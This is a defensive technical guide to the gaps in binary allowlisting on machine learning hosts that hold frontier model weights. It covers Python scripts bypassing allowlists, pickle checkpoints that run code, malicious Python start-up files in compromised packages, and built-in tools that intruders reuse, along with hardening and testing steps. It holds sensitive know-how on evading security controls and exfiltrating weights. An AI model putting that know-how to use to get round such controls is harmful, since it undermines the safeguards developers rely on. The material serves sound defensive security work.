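# Interpreters, notebooks and dynamic research code under binary allowlisting

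## What binary allowlisting checks and what it misses

Binary allowlisting is a security control that lets a computer start only the programs its administrators have already approved. Antivirus software instead lets a program run unless it recognises the program as malicious, so it may miss new malware. An allowlist stops any unapproved program from starting, even if nobody has identified it as malware.

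AI developers use binary allowlisting, among many other controls, to protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that hold its abilities. RAND (2024), the American policy research organisation, judged weights most worth guarding because a thief who has them can skip nearly all the expense of building the model. Its report cites a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, and puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). A thief can also use the model without its developer's monitoring. What code can run on a machine that can read the weights therefore matters a great deal. But research machines mostly run recently written Python code, which binary allowlisting does almost nothing to restrict.

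### How an allowlist decides

A program starts when another program, such as a terminal window, requests that the operating system execute a file. On Linux and macOS, this request is a system call (a call to the core of the operating system) named execve. The allowlisting tool intercepts the request, identifies the file, looks for a matching rule, and allows or refuses the request before the file's first instruction runs.

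Allowlisting tools mainly identify files by hash, signature or path. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, so changing one byte changes the hash. A signature is a cryptographic mark that shows which developer released the file. A path is the file's location on the disk.

Santa, an open-source allowlisting tool for macOS, shows how these fit together. Google created it in 2014, and North Pole Security, a company that Santa's original creators founded, took over its development in 2024. According to North Pole Security's *Binary Authorization*, Santa looks for a match in a fixed order, from narrow rules to broad ones:

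1. the hash in the program's code signature, which picks out one version of one program;
2. the hash of the whole file;
3. the signing ID, a name that the developer gives the program and that normally survives updates;
4. the certificate that the developer signed with, which may cover any number of programs;
5. the team ID, which covers everything from one Apple developer account;
6. path patterns, along with an optional block on programs whose signatures are broken;
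7. the general mode of the machine, which settles what happens to a program that nothing above has matched.

Santa checks narrower rules first and stops at the first match, so an administrator can approve everything from a publisher and still ban that publisher's file-sharing app with a narrower rule.

A hash rule approves only the exact binary somebody examined, so each update needs a new rule. A certificate rule continues to work after updates, but it requires trust in the publisher because it approves anything they sign in future. Santa also does not check whether the certificate has expired or whether its issuer has revoked it.

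Binary allowlisting is difficult for software developers because they constantly compile new programs that nobody has approved. With Santa's optional transitive allowlisting, an administrator marks a compiler (or, more often, the last tool in the build chain) as trusted, and Santa then approves each program file that tool writes, for six months and only on that machine. This lets developers keep working, but an intruder who can run the trusted compiler can also create approved programs. The allowlist on a developer's machine may therefore be much looser than it appears from the list of rules.

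### One script, started two ways

Suppose a researcher has written a training script, `train.py`. There are two common ways to run it from a terminal.

If the researcher types `./train.py`, the terminal asks the operating system to execute that file. The file's first line names an interpreter, a program that reads instructions as text and carries them out, and the operating system starts the interpreter and passes it the script. Because the operating system is treating `train.py` itself as something to execute, it checks that the file has execute permission, and a security policy can also check the file's hash or signature.

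If the researcher types `python train.py`, the terminal sends the operating system a request to execute Python. The policy allows it because Python is on the list. Python then opens `train.py` with an ordinary read request, as a text editor would, and runs the code in it. The operating system never receives a request to execute `train.py`, and the file does not need execute permission.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* calls these direct and indirect execution. In a 2024 conference talk, *Closing the script execution control gap*, Mickaël Salaün, a Microsoft engineer who has worked on closing the gap in Linux, explained that it exists because the kernel, the core of the operating system, can only control access to things it manages, while interpreters run scripts without checking the system's security policy. An interpreter on Linux can now request a check before it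 runs a script, but the default is still to interpret everything.

Indirect execution does not need a script file either. A user can type Python straight into the interpreter or pass it a line of code on the command line, leaving no script file to hash. According to the Linux kernel documentation, such interactive commands would be much harder to check.

Santa does not check the direct form either. North Pole Security's *Known limitations* says that Santa ignores any execution that isn't a binary (a file of compiled machine code). On a Mac running Santa, both of the researcher's commands work as long as Python is approved. The developers judged that the benefit of managing scripts did not justify the burden on administrators, and several applications write temporary scripts that a block might break. They say they would reconsider, perhaps by making script checks optional.

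That seems a fair judgement for a fleet of office laptops. But it wasn't made for machines that hold frontier model weights, where one bad script can do far more harm, so anyone who relies on a tool like Santa there has to reassess the risk. Santa's more elaborate rules can check a program's command-line arguments, so an administrator could block Python when somebody starts it with certain options. But such a rule matches only the name `train.py`, so an intruder who can edit the file can get past it by changing the contents and keeping the name.

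### Why approving Python approves everything written in it

A binary allowlist decides whether a program can run by checking its executable file. For a Python script, that file is the Python interpreter, and the allowlist doesn't check the script itself. An administrator who approves Python so that `train.py` can run therefore also allows every other program written in Python.

According to the Linux kernel documentation, Python scripts on a server can use arbitrary system calls and access arbitrary files. The user account's permissions and any firewalls still apply. A dozen lines of Python are enough to open a file of weights, split it into pieces and send them over the network. If the script runs under an account that can read the weights, as a training or evaluation job often must, the allowlist records only that an approved interpreter started, which is also what it records during ordinary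 work.

Not every interpreter is this dangerous. The kernel documentation contrasts Python on a server with the JavaScript engine in a web browser, which should already run inside a sandbox that keeps it away from the user's files. Python is a problem on a research machine because it is both a general-purpose language and able to reach valuable things.

Blocking Python is the obvious remedy and the standard advice. MITRE ATT&CK's *Execution Prevention* (2019, last revised May 2026), an entry in a widely used public catalogue of attackers' techniques and defences against them, recommends denylisting Python "where not required". The entry also suggests a restricted mode for PowerShell, the Windows scripting language, that leaves the language usable, but it offers no equivalent for Python.

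Researchers need Python on a machine learning host. They write their training loops, evaluations and data processing in it, and they use it to drive the main machine learning frameworks. Removing it would block Python scripts but make the host useless to most of the people who need it. Approving only one exact build of Python, by hash, is useful for keeping out a tampered interpreter, but the genuine one will still run an intruder's script.

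### What it still stops

A working allowlist still blocks the compiled tools that intruders commonly bring with them, for instance to control a machine remotely or collect passwords. MITRE ATT&CK also recommends application control against unapproved remote-access software, unapproved virtual machines, and malware that uses the name of a trusted program (provided that the rule identifies programs by something other than their names).

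A driver is code that runs inside the operating system's kernel. Attackers sometimes install a legitimate driver with a known flaw and exploit it to run their own code in the kernel, where that code can tamper with the allowlisting tool itself. MITRE ATT&CK therefore advises blocking drivers with known vulnerabilities, a protection that does not depend on how scripts behave.

Protection against malicious libraries depends on the product. A library is a file of code that a program loads after it has started. MITRE ATT&CK recommends tools that can block unapproved libraries, but Santa can't do this because it checks programs only when they start. North Pole Security says Santa does not protect against libraries that a program loads while running or libraries that someone has replaced on disk.

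An intruder who meets a good allowlist can still rewrite their tools in Python or use legitimate programs already on the machine. Security people call the second approach living off the land, and RAND counts it as running unauthorized code even though it may bring no new code onto the system. How much an allowlist hinders intruders depends almost entirely on who they are. It stops those who rely on ready-made malware, but delays those who can write Python by perhaps an afternoon.

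### Which attackers, and at which level

Most discussion of weight security now uses the scale from RAND's 2024 report. The report sorts attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the protection a system would need to thwart attackers in the category with the same number, and the levels are cumulative. RAND drew up a benchmark list of measures for each level from the literature and from interviews with about thirty experts. The software requirements become much stricter at higher levels.

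| Level | Attackers it should thwart | What RAND asks about software |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Review a program's reputation before adopting it |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Review the security of vendors and suppliers |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Track all installed software and block what is known to be a problem |
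| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Allow only trusted applications to execute |
| SL5 | OC5: the top-priority operations of the most capable states | Use only software built in-house or by an extremely reliable source |

Allowlisting first appears at SL4, as "Strict application allowlisting (especially for sandboxes)". It applies to devices with access, and each application must first pass a thorough review for significant vulnerabilities, "unless an important business need exists". RAND warns that popular machine learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they depend on so much other software, and that securing them or building a replacement would take a very significant effort.

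The warning suggests that RAND had more in mind than a list of approved executables, since a machine learning platform consists largely of libraries and Python code. But the recommendation contains no rule for scripts or interpreters. Python would surely qualify as an important business need, so a company could meet the letter of the measure without restricting which scripts Python runs. The SL4 benchmark has a stricter rule elsewhere, for developers who protect weights with confidential computing, which uses hardware to seal off part of a processor. RAND wants the sealed part to run only code that somebody has specified in advance, audited and signed, and this rule applies to the code itself, whichever program runs it.

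These benchmarks are informed opinion, and RAND says they are not a standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5, most of all over measures that would slow research. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) kept the five levels for weights and added a parallel set for protecting research ideas.

### What Anthropic has said

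In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a level on the company's own scale of precautions. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the company had "implemented binary allowlisting mechanisms" to help protect employees' devices from compromise. It says that these mechanisms and software that watches devices for suspicious behaviour together block "less sophisticated malware on Anthropic devices".

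ASL-3 covers attackers including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, "basic insiders" and state-sponsored groups carrying out undifferentiated attacks. Anthropic puts sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers out of scope. This scope is close to RAND's OC3, so Anthropic adopted allowlisting, in some form, about one level earlier than RAND recommends in its benchmark.

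The claim for binary allowlisting, that it stops less sophisticated malware, is more modest than the claim for the security programme around it. In its shorter public announcement, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave, and said that they primarily target "sophisticated non-state actors". Such attackers know how to run a Python script, so although allowlisting is a sensible layer of defence, other layers would have to provide most of the protection against them.

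Anthropic's account of its security measures does not mention scripts or interpreters. It also does not name the allowlisting product, explain how the rules treat programs that developers compile themselves, or make clear whether the allowlist covers the servers that hold the weights as well as staff laptops. Companies have good reasons not to publish such details, but without them an outsider cannot tell from the phrase "binary allowlisting" whether the gap is open or closed. Anthropic also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as work still to do, but an approved copy of Python running an unreviewed script would probably not be counted as an exception, because an ordinary allowlist permits it.

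## Listing every way data becomes code on a machine learning host

The first step in closing the gap is to list every way that something other than an approved program can become running code. A team that skips this step may lock down scripts thoroughly and still let an intruder in through a package or a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights, usually with whatever else a job needs to resume training). The most practical way to start is to follow one ordinary job, in this case a training run in PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine learning framework, on a Linux host whose allowlist includes Python.

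### One training job, from launch to checkpoint

The job starts with a launch script, which is text that a shell interprets. Many launch scripts first install packages with pip, Python's package installer. If a package comes as a wheel, pip only unpacks an archive, but if it comes as source code, pip runs the package's build script with all the user's permissions before anyone imports the package.

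The launch script then starts Python, which may run other code before the first line of `train.py`. Python looks in its package directory, site-packages, for files ending in `.pth`. These normally add folders to the list that Python searches for modules, but Python also executes any line in them that starts with `import`, as StepSecurity, a software security company, explains. Python also imports a module called `sitecustomize` if it finds one. PyTorch checkpoints often end in `.pth` too. They are unrelated to the files in site-packages, but they can also carry code, and a search for `.pth` will find both.

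Python next loads the script and its imports, often more than a thousand modules. It takes the first match on its search path, so a file named `random.py` in the wrong folder can replace the standard module of that name. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), a design document for the Python language, describes this hazard. Python also saves a compiled form of each module, called bytecode, and loads that the next time, so the file that runs may not be the one a reviewer read.

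Some modules are native extensions, which contain machine code. Python loads them by mapping the files into memory as executable, without starting a new program. The LD_PRELOAD environment variable can also make Linux load an extra library into a program as it starts. The Linux kernel documentation therefore recommends checking libraries as well as scripts.

The job then reads its settings from a configuration file. Most settings are harmless values such as a learning rate, but some tools let a setting specify a function to call. In Hydra, a configuration tool popular with machine learning researchers, the `_target_` field does this. Researchers use the field to swap components without editing code, but anyone who can edit the file can also use it to call a different function.

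Python's `exec` and `eval` functions run text as code, wherever the text came from. Banning them would break ordinary programs, because Python's standard library uses `exec` to generate methods for data classes. PyTorch can also compile new machine code at runtime. If a job uses several machines, its processes may send each other Python objects in the pickle format, which PyTorch also uses for checkpoints, and unpacking one can run code.

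Researchers also pass code to Python on the command line or through standard input, typically while debugging. *PEP 551* (Dower, 2017), a proposal Dower later withdrew, gives a single command that downloads a program, decodes it and runs it without writing a file.

The table lists these routes. "File open" means an ordinary read request.

| Route | What Linux can observe | Kind of control that could act |
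|---|---|---|
| Script handed to an interpreter | Start of the interpreter; file open | Interpreter that checks scripts; code signing |
| Imported modules and cached bytecode | File open | Interpreter that checks modules; read-only package folders |
| Code on the command line | Start of Python, with the code in its arguments | Interpreter that refuses such code |
| Code through standard input | Start of Python; a read from a pipe or terminal | Interpreter that refuses such code |
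| Text passed to `exec` or `eval` | Nothing specific to the code | Auditing inside Python; confinement |
| Start-up files in site-packages | File open each time Python starts | File integrity checks; restricted start-up |
| Native extensions and preloaded libraries | File open; executable memory mapping | Integrity checks when Linux maps the file |
| Package build scripts | Starts of Python, shells and compilers; file writes | Building packages on a separate machine |
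| Configuration that names functions | File open | Approved list of function names; signed configuration |
| Checkpoints in pickle format | File open | Restricted loader; a format that holds only data |
| Python objects from another process | A read from a network connection or pipe | Authenticated connections; confinement |
| Code compiled during the run | Sometimes a compiler start; executable memory | Limits on executable memory; prebuilt code |

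For most rows, Linux can detect that Python read data but not that Python ran it as code. A control at the operating system level must therefore either rely on the interpreter or limit what the process can do, whatever code it runs.

### Why loading a checkpoint can run code

According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the standard `torch.save` function writes a checkpoint as an archive, with the numbers in one folder and a file called `data.pkl` beside them. That file is in pickle format and describes how to reassemble the numbers into Python objects.

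A pickle file is a list of instructions for a simple machine inside Python. To rebuild a tensor (an array of numbers), the loader goes through roughly these steps:

1. It reads the name of a module and a function, imports the module and finds the function.
2. It reads the arguments, such as the tensor's shape and the location of its numbers.
3. It calls the function with those arguments and keeps the result.

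An attacker can write a pickle that names a harmful function, such as one that runs a shell command, and Python's standard loader will call it. The call happens during loading, so inspecting the object afterwards is too late. The attacker doesn't need a bug in Python, because the pickle format rebuilds objects by calling functions.

A checkpoint file is one of the worst places for hidden code on a host that reads weights, because the process that loads the file can normally read the weights and opens such files routinely.

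### What `weights_only` changes

PyTorch's developers responded with a restricted loader, which programmers select by setting `weights_only=True`. According to comments in PyTorch's source code, the loader looks up each name from the file in a fixed dictionary instead of importing it. The dictionary holds tensor types, the functions that rebuild tensors and a few ordinary containers. If a name isn't there, loading stops with an error. Users can add other functions and classes they trust.

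PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`* introduced the setting, which was off by default. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it has been on unless the program supplies its own pickle module or turns it off. This is a big improvement because a plain call to `torch.load` no longer runs any function named in the file.

Programs can still get the old behaviour in several ways. They can pass `weights_only=False`, which PyTorch recommends for old checkpoints that contain a whole model object instead of just its weights. The error message for a blocked file also mentions this option, but warns that it should be used only for trusted files. One environment variable restores the old default for every call that doesn't specify the setting, while another forces the restricted loader everywhere. Neither the new default nor these settings affect code that calls Python's pickle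 module directly, as some data-processing libraries do. An inventory needs to record all of these, since the PyTorch version alone doesn't determine which loader a job uses.

The restricted loader has had flaws too. In April 2025 PyTorch's maintainers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, which let a crafted file run code despite `weights_only=True` in versions up to 2.5.1. In January 2026 they disclosed CVE-2026-24747, which could let a crafted checkpoint corrupt memory and possibly run code in versions before 2.10. PyTorch had already documented in October 2025 that the setting does not prevent denial of service and that memory corruption may still be possible. A file can also load normally but contain a tensor that makes later code read or write memory out of bounds.

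`weights_only` is therefore a sensible default for files from colleagues, but it doesn't make a stranger's checkpoint safe to open on a host that holds frontier weights. The remaining risk depends mostly on bugs in PyTorch's own code, which are harder to exploit than plain pickle but well within a capable state's abilities.

PyTorch's `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint` function also helps with the inventory. It reads a checkpoint's instructions without executing them and lists the functions and classes that the restricted loader would refuse. A team can run it on all its stored checkpoints to find which ones depend on extra code. An empty list doesn't prove that a checkpoint is safe, because the function can miss types that the file constructs during loading. In PyTorch's example, which uses the numerical library NumPy, loading fails even after the user has approved every name on the list.

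### What safetensors changes

Safetensors, a format from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, removes the instructions. A file starts with the length of its header, followed by the header itself, which lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position in the file, and then the raw numbers. The format has no way to name a function, so the loader has nothing to call. A bug in the loader could still cause harm, but its task is much simpler than deciding which function calls are safe.

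The safetensors format stores only tensors and short text labels, but a training checkpoint may also hold the state of the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights), the position in the dataset and other Python objects. A team has to store those in another plain format or keep them in a pickle file next to the weights, and loading the pickle file can run arbitrary code.

A safetensors file also doesn't contain the program that defines the model. Hugging Face's Transformers library has an option, `trust_remote_code`, that lets it download Python files from a model's repository and run them. A researcher who turns it on may run somebody else's code even when the weights are inert. The inventory should therefore list the model's code separately from the format of its weights.

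### A package that ran whenever Python started

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that gives programs a common way to call many companies' language models. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the company's own account, says the malicious code appeared to look for passwords, keys and cloud credentials, encrypt them and send them to an outside server.

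Version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM had malicious code in one of the package's modules, and version 1.82.8 also had a `.pth` start-up file. In his blog entry *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, Willison (2026) pointed out that the first version did nothing until a program imported the affected module, while installing the second was enough. After that, any Python program run in that environment would trigger the malicious code, even if it never used LiteLLM.

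Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure seems more likely, because that many downloads in 40 minutes would be nearly 3,000 a minute, well above the package's usual rate of about 1,700. A download does not necessarily mean an infected machine. PyPI also estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs did not specify a version and fetched the newest. A launch script that installs packages this way can run different code from one day to the next without anyone editing it.

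It happened again on 21 October 2026, after the company had tightened its release process. LiteLLM (2026) reported that its pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version. The malicious code was again in Python start-up files, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German trade report, notes that the official source code for that version was clean. A reviewer who read the public source and checked the signature could therefore have approved the malicious package, so an inventory has to list the files actually on the host.

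LiteLLM is more likely to be used in evaluation tools than in a training loop, but attackers have also compromised training software. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, contains an advisory from Lightning AI about two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning in April 2026. The framework runs the training loop, so its code shares a process with the weights. The advisory describes apparent credential theft, and code in the same position could also read the weights.

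### How to trace a real job

The team should first search the files already on disk, checking every Python environment for start-up files and every code repository for calls that load pickles or run text. FutureSearch, which discovered the March malware, also advised searching package caches, since a later installation may reuse an infected copy. The search should use shell tools such as `find`, because starting Python, or even pip, would run any malicious start-up file. IT-Administrator reports that, for this reason, LiteLLM told its users after the October attack not to run pip first.

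The next step is to watch jobs run. Linux's audit system can record chosen system calls, along with the process and user that made them. A workable procedure is:

1. Build a copy of the weight-reading host with the same software but worthless weights.
2. Start recording before the job's first process, because Python reads its start-up files almost at once.
3. Record every program start with its arguments.
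4. Record every file that the job's processes open. Training data will swamp the log, so filter out data folders, but only after checking that they hold no code or pickles.
5. Record every request for executable memory. If there is a file behind it, the job is probably loading a library; if not, it may be generating code.
6. Assign each record to a row of the table, and investigate whatever fits none.

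How long to watch a host depends on how varied its work is. An hour of training will show most of the imports, but some code loads only when a job resumes, crashes, evaluates a model or saves its final checkpoint. The team should trigger each of these events deliberately, and also upgrade a package. After that, four weeks of normal use is a reasonable rule of thumb, long enough to include weekly and most monthly jobs. New files will keep appearing as long as researchers write code, so the team should count new routes instead. That count should fall to zero well before the four weeks end.

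Even a long trace has large gaps. It can show that Python opened a configuration file or a checkpoint, but not which functions the file made Python call. Text that a running program downloads and passes to `exec` appears only as network traffic. When hundreds of modules are loaded from a zip archive, the trace may show only a single file open. Python's audit events can fill some of these gaps.

A trace also records only what the watched jobs did. If nobody on the team uses a `sitecustomize` file, it will never appear in the log, but Python will still run one if an intruder adds it. The team therefore needs the list of routes from the documentation as well as the trace.

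### Checking that the list is complete enough

The team should first test the list on jobs that weren't used to build it, preferably from a different research group. Every program start, code file and piece of executable memory in the new trace should fit a row. At the end of each job, the team should also compare the trace with `sys.modules`, Python's list of loaded modules. Except for modules built into Python, which have no file, any module without a matching file or archive in the trace was loaded in a way the trace doesn't cover.

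Dower suggests a similar comparison using Python's audit events. An import event normally comes with events for opening and compiling the file, so an import event without them may mean someone is avoiding the audit. Cached bytecode is a harmless cause of the same pattern, so the team should delete it before the test.

The second test is to plant a harmless marker in every route on the list, including start-up files, package build scripts and pickle files. The marker is a line of code that writes a unique word to a log. Each marker should run unless a control already blocks that route, and its trace should match the table. If a marker runs where the team expected a block, or leaves a different trace, that row of the table is wrong.

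The list is complete enough to work from when the team can classify everything the new jobs produce and every marker gives the result listed in its row. Neither test can find a route that no job uses and nobody has thought of. The team should repeat both tests after each upgrade of Python, PyTorch or the launch tools, since a new version can open or close a route, as PyTorch 2.6 did when it changed what a plain `torch.load` call allows.

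## Removing and watching tools already on the machine

Many routes in the inventory use programs that came with the machine, such as a shell, a compiler or a package installer. Intruders use these same tools to live off the land (LOTL). Once a team knows how code can start on a host, it should remove the tools the host doesn't need and control the rest.

### Why a trusted tool passes the allowlist

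A hash or signature identifies a program but doesn't show who is running it or why. If an administrator approves a file-transfer program, an intruder who gets into the same machine can run it too.

The main official guidance on these tools is *Joint Guidance Identifying and Mitigating LOTL* (2024), written by CISA, the American cyber defence agency, with the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Its version history lists no later edition. CISA warns that trusted hashes and signatures can mislead defenders into thinking a tool is safe for every user.

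An intruder looks for tools with one or more of these functions:

- Running other code. Interpreters exist to do this, but some text editors and archive programs can also start a shell.
- Moving files. Copying, compression and upload tools can collect data and send it elsewhere.
- Reading another process's memory. Debuggers do this to help programmers find faults, but the memory may also hold passwords, keys or weights.
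- Opening connections. Remote-login and network tools can reach other machines, or let somebody outside send commands in.

Some tools also run with more permissions than the person who starts them has. On Linux, a file with the setuid bit runs with its owner's permissions, and the owner is usually the administrator account.

### How Volt Typhoon used built-in tools

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* describes how the group broke into communications, energy, transport and water organisations and kept access to some of them for at least five years.

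The group typically got in through a flaw in a firewall or other network device, obtained an administrator's password, then worked through that account. It rarely used malware after the break-in. To steal a whole network's passwords, it used built-in Windows utilities to take a snapshot of the server that manages user accounts, then copied the account database from the snapshot. An ordinary allowlist would approve those utilities because administrators use them for backups and repairs.

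Volt Typhoon brought some tools of its own. CISA mentions a password-stealing program, a proxy for remote control and a free forensic program that captures a computer's memory. A strict allowlist would probably have blocked these, so it would have made the group's work harder but wouldn't have stopped them.

The case is only indirect evidence about how a state would go after model weights, because the published techniques are mostly for Windows and the agencies believe the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis, not to steal secrets. But it shows that a state group can work for years mainly with software its victims trust. CISA also reports that its red teams, staff who attack an organisation with its permission, have shown how an attacker could take over a whole network with "little to no investment in tooling".

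### What the public catalogues contain

LOLBAS (Living Off the Land Binaries and Scripts) is a public catalogue for Windows that began in 2018. To qualify, a file must carry Microsoft's signature, have some unexpected function and be useful to a skilled attacker. An intended function also counts if it can be used to get past an allowlist.

GTFOBins is the equivalent for Unix systems, including Linux. It lists programs that can get around local security restrictions on a misconfigured system. Splunk's *Linux Living Off The Land* explains that the listed functions are normal features, not vulnerabilities. An entry in either catalogue describes what a legitimate program can do for an intruder who can start it, and installing the latest update usually won't prevent this.

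Microsoft has a narrower list of legitimate programs that an attacker can use to get around App Control, the allowlisting system built into Windows. Microsoft's *Application Control for Windows* now calls the list "Applications that can bypass App Control and how to block them". BornCity's *Windows Defender Application Control* (2022) reproduces a version that includes compilers, debuggers and script hosts, with Microsoft's advice to block each one unless the organisation specifically needs it. According to Microsoft, Australia's Essential Eight, a government set of security measures, requires organisations to apply the list at the upper two of its three maturity levels.

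None of these lists is complete. Researchers keep finding new entries, and the security testing company Pentera (2023) found 12 for LOLBAS in a single project. LOLBAS also excludes software from companies other than Microsoft. Pentera's *The LOL Isn't So Funny When It Bites You in the BAS* gives PyCharm, a popular Python editor, as an example of an excluded program that attackers could in theory use to download and run files. A tool that an AI company wrote for its own researchers won't be in any public catalogue.

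Published block rules can also contain mistakes. Varonis' *Copy-Paste Pitfalls* (2025) describes two swapped digits in a version number in Microsoft's suggested rules for AppLocker, an older Windows allowlisting tool. The error could let some versions of a blocked program run. A team should therefore test any rules it copies. It should also search its image (the standard set of files from which it builds each machine or container) for every program in the catalogues, then itself check the remaining programs for the four functions.

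### Everyday tools on a machine learning host

Researchers routinely use debuggers on training hosts, so a debugger there is less suspicious than one on an accountant's laptop. They also use several other tools that are at least as useful to an intruder.

Compilers turn source code into new programs. An allowlist should stop such a program from starting, but Python may still be able to load the same code as a library. Debuggers and some profilers, which measure where a program spends its time, can read a running process's memory. During training, the weights are mostly in accelerator memory, but they usually pass through host memory when a job loads or saves a checkpoint.

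Cluster schedulers distribute jobs across many machines, so an intruder on one host may be able to use the scheduler's client to start a program on another, where it will look like any other job. Container clients start software from an image with its own files. An intruder who can choose the image can include a set of tools in it, and one who can also choose the container's settings may be able to open the host's files. Removing the client program isn't enough, because Python programs can also control the container systems Docker and Kubernetes through a library, as MITRE ATT&CK notes. The team also has to remove the job's permission to contact the container service.

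Cloud storage clients are probably the most dangerous of these tools on a host that reads weights. They can move very large files quickly and often already have working credentials. CISA warns that intruders use cloud providers' command-line tools to steal data. It also warns against firewall rules that allow all of a cloud provider's addresses, since an intruder can rent space there.

### How to cut down an image

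CISA advises organisations to uninstall software that a host doesn't require, choose a small set of administrative tools, log those in detail, and block or raise an alert on all others. MITRE ATT&CK recommends minimal images and read-only file systems for containers. On a training host, a team can put this advice into practice as follows:

1. List every executable file in the image and mark those with the setuid bit. Compare the list with the trace of real jobs from the inventory.
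2. Build a new image from a small base, adding only what the jobs used. This is safer than deleting programs from a full image, where anything that nobody notices stays.
3. Move package installers, build tools and debuggers to machines that cannot read the weights. Build packages there, copy over the finished files, and make the system folders on the training host read-only.
4. Delete the allowlist rules for the removed tools. If a broad publisher rule still covers one of them, add a specific block.
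5. Limit each remaining tool to the users who need it and, where possible, to the right parent process (the program that starts it). File permissions can do the first, and SELinux or AppArmor, two security systems for Linux, can do the second.
6. Record every start of the remaining tools and send the records to another machine at once.

Teams can easily forget the fourth step. If the old rule is still there, an intruder can bring back a genuine copy of the deleted program, and the allowlist will approve it. Volt Typhoon did something similar in one break-in, downloading an outdated copy of a real Microsoft library and using it to extract passwords from memory.

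The team should repeat the procedure on the host that runs its containers. A container image with no shell gives little protection if an intruder can escape to a host with a full set of tools.

### Alerting on unusual use

An alert needs a baseline, which is a record of how people and jobs normally use each tool. CISA gives the example of a tool that always runs under one user or with one set of arguments, so any other use is worth checking. It also recommends watching for odd parent processes, such as a text editor that starts a network tool.

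The baseline should come from a freshly built test host, because a live one may already have an intruder on it. Volt Typhoon stayed on some networks for five years, so a baseline built from a month of ordinary logs could easily include an intruder's activity.

A careful intruder will also try to match normal activity. According to CISA, Volt Typhoon studied its targets' normal behaviour and may sometimes have avoided using stolen passwords outside working hours, so alerts based on the time of day are weak against such a group. An upload to a new storage account or a debugger attached to someone else's job is harder to disguise. The group also selectively deleted logs, so records have to be sent off the machine immediately.

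Monitoring can also produce too many alerts. *PRC State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land to Evade Detection*, a 2023 joint advisory, cautions that many of the commands it lists also appear in ordinary administration. Removing tools first leaves the team fewer legitimate uses to sort through.

### Sorting the tools of one training image

Suppose a team trains a model with PyTorch on several Linux hosts. The job saves its checkpoints to cloud storage, and the trace shows that PyTorch calls a C compiler during the run. The team might sort the image like this:

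| Tool | What an intruder could do with it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Package installer | Install and run new code | Remove; build packages elsewhere |
| Debugger | Read the training process's memory | Remove; debug on a test host |
| Perl and text editors | Run code outside any controls on Python | Remove |
| Download and remote-login clients | Fetch tools, send files, reach other hosts | Remove |
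| Container client | Start an image full of other tools | Remove, along with access to the container service |
| C compiler | Create new machine code | Restrict to the job's account, with Python as parent |
| Scheduler client | Start programs on other hosts | Restrict to the current job; refuse new jobs from training hosts |
| Cloud storage client | Copy weights to an outside account | Restrict to the job's account and the company's own storage |
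| Profiler | Look inside a running job | Restrict to jobs that it starts itself |
| Shell | Run any script | Watch; alert if one starts after the launch phase |
| Basic file tools | Read and copy files | Watch; alert on unusual use in checkpoint folders |
| Python | All of the above | Watch, and add controls inside Python |

The restrictions vary in strength. An intruder inside the training process can still use the compiler, because Python is allowed to launch it. The storage restriction is stronger if the network enforces it, because otherwise an intruder could use the same client to log in to their own account.

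Another team might sort the tools differently. CISA says defenders should not block these tools indiscriminately, because administrators need them. For example, someone may have to debug a fault on the training host if it appears only with the real weights. The team could keep a second image with a debugger for this, and let a named person use it for a few hours with full logging.

### What removal gains while Python remains

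Deleting tools such as the download client does little to hinder an intruder who already controls the training process, because Python can do most of what those tools did. It can even call the operating system functions that a debugger uses.

Removal still helps, mainly because it leaves intruders fewer ways to avoid controls on Python. A team may later make Python refuse unapproved scripts or log what it runs, but those controls would be of little use if an intruder could switch to Perl.

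Removing setuid programs also takes away a route to administrator rights that Python can't easily replace, because Python normally has only the permissions of the account that runs it. Some attacks begin with a flaw that only lets the intruder start a program already on the machine, usually a shell. These attacks may fail on an image without a shell, but the training image in the example still has one for its launch script.

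Removing a tool also makes alerts easier to interpret. If researchers download files with a command-line tool every day, the security team learns nothing from one more download. On a host without that tool, even a failed attempt to start it is worth investigating.

Sometimes the team can block what a tool does without removing the tool. Linux's Yama security module can stop ordinary processes from reading each other's memory, whether they use a debugger or Python. Some jobs share data between processes this way, so the team should test the setting first. The setting doesn't protect the weights from code inside the training process, which can read them without any special tool. Stopping that code from sending the weights out requires confinement.

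### How to check the result

The team should run these tests on a copy of the training host with worthless weights:

1. Compare the executables on the host with a new trace. Every program that never ran should have a written reason to be there and a named owner.
2. Copy a genuine version of each removed tool back onto the host and try to start it. The allowlist should refuse it.
3. Start each restricted tool as the wrong user, and then from the wrong parent process. Both attempts should fail and raise an alert.
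4. Use each watched tool in a harmless but unusual way, without warning the people who handle alerts. Somebody should investigate within the time that the team has set.
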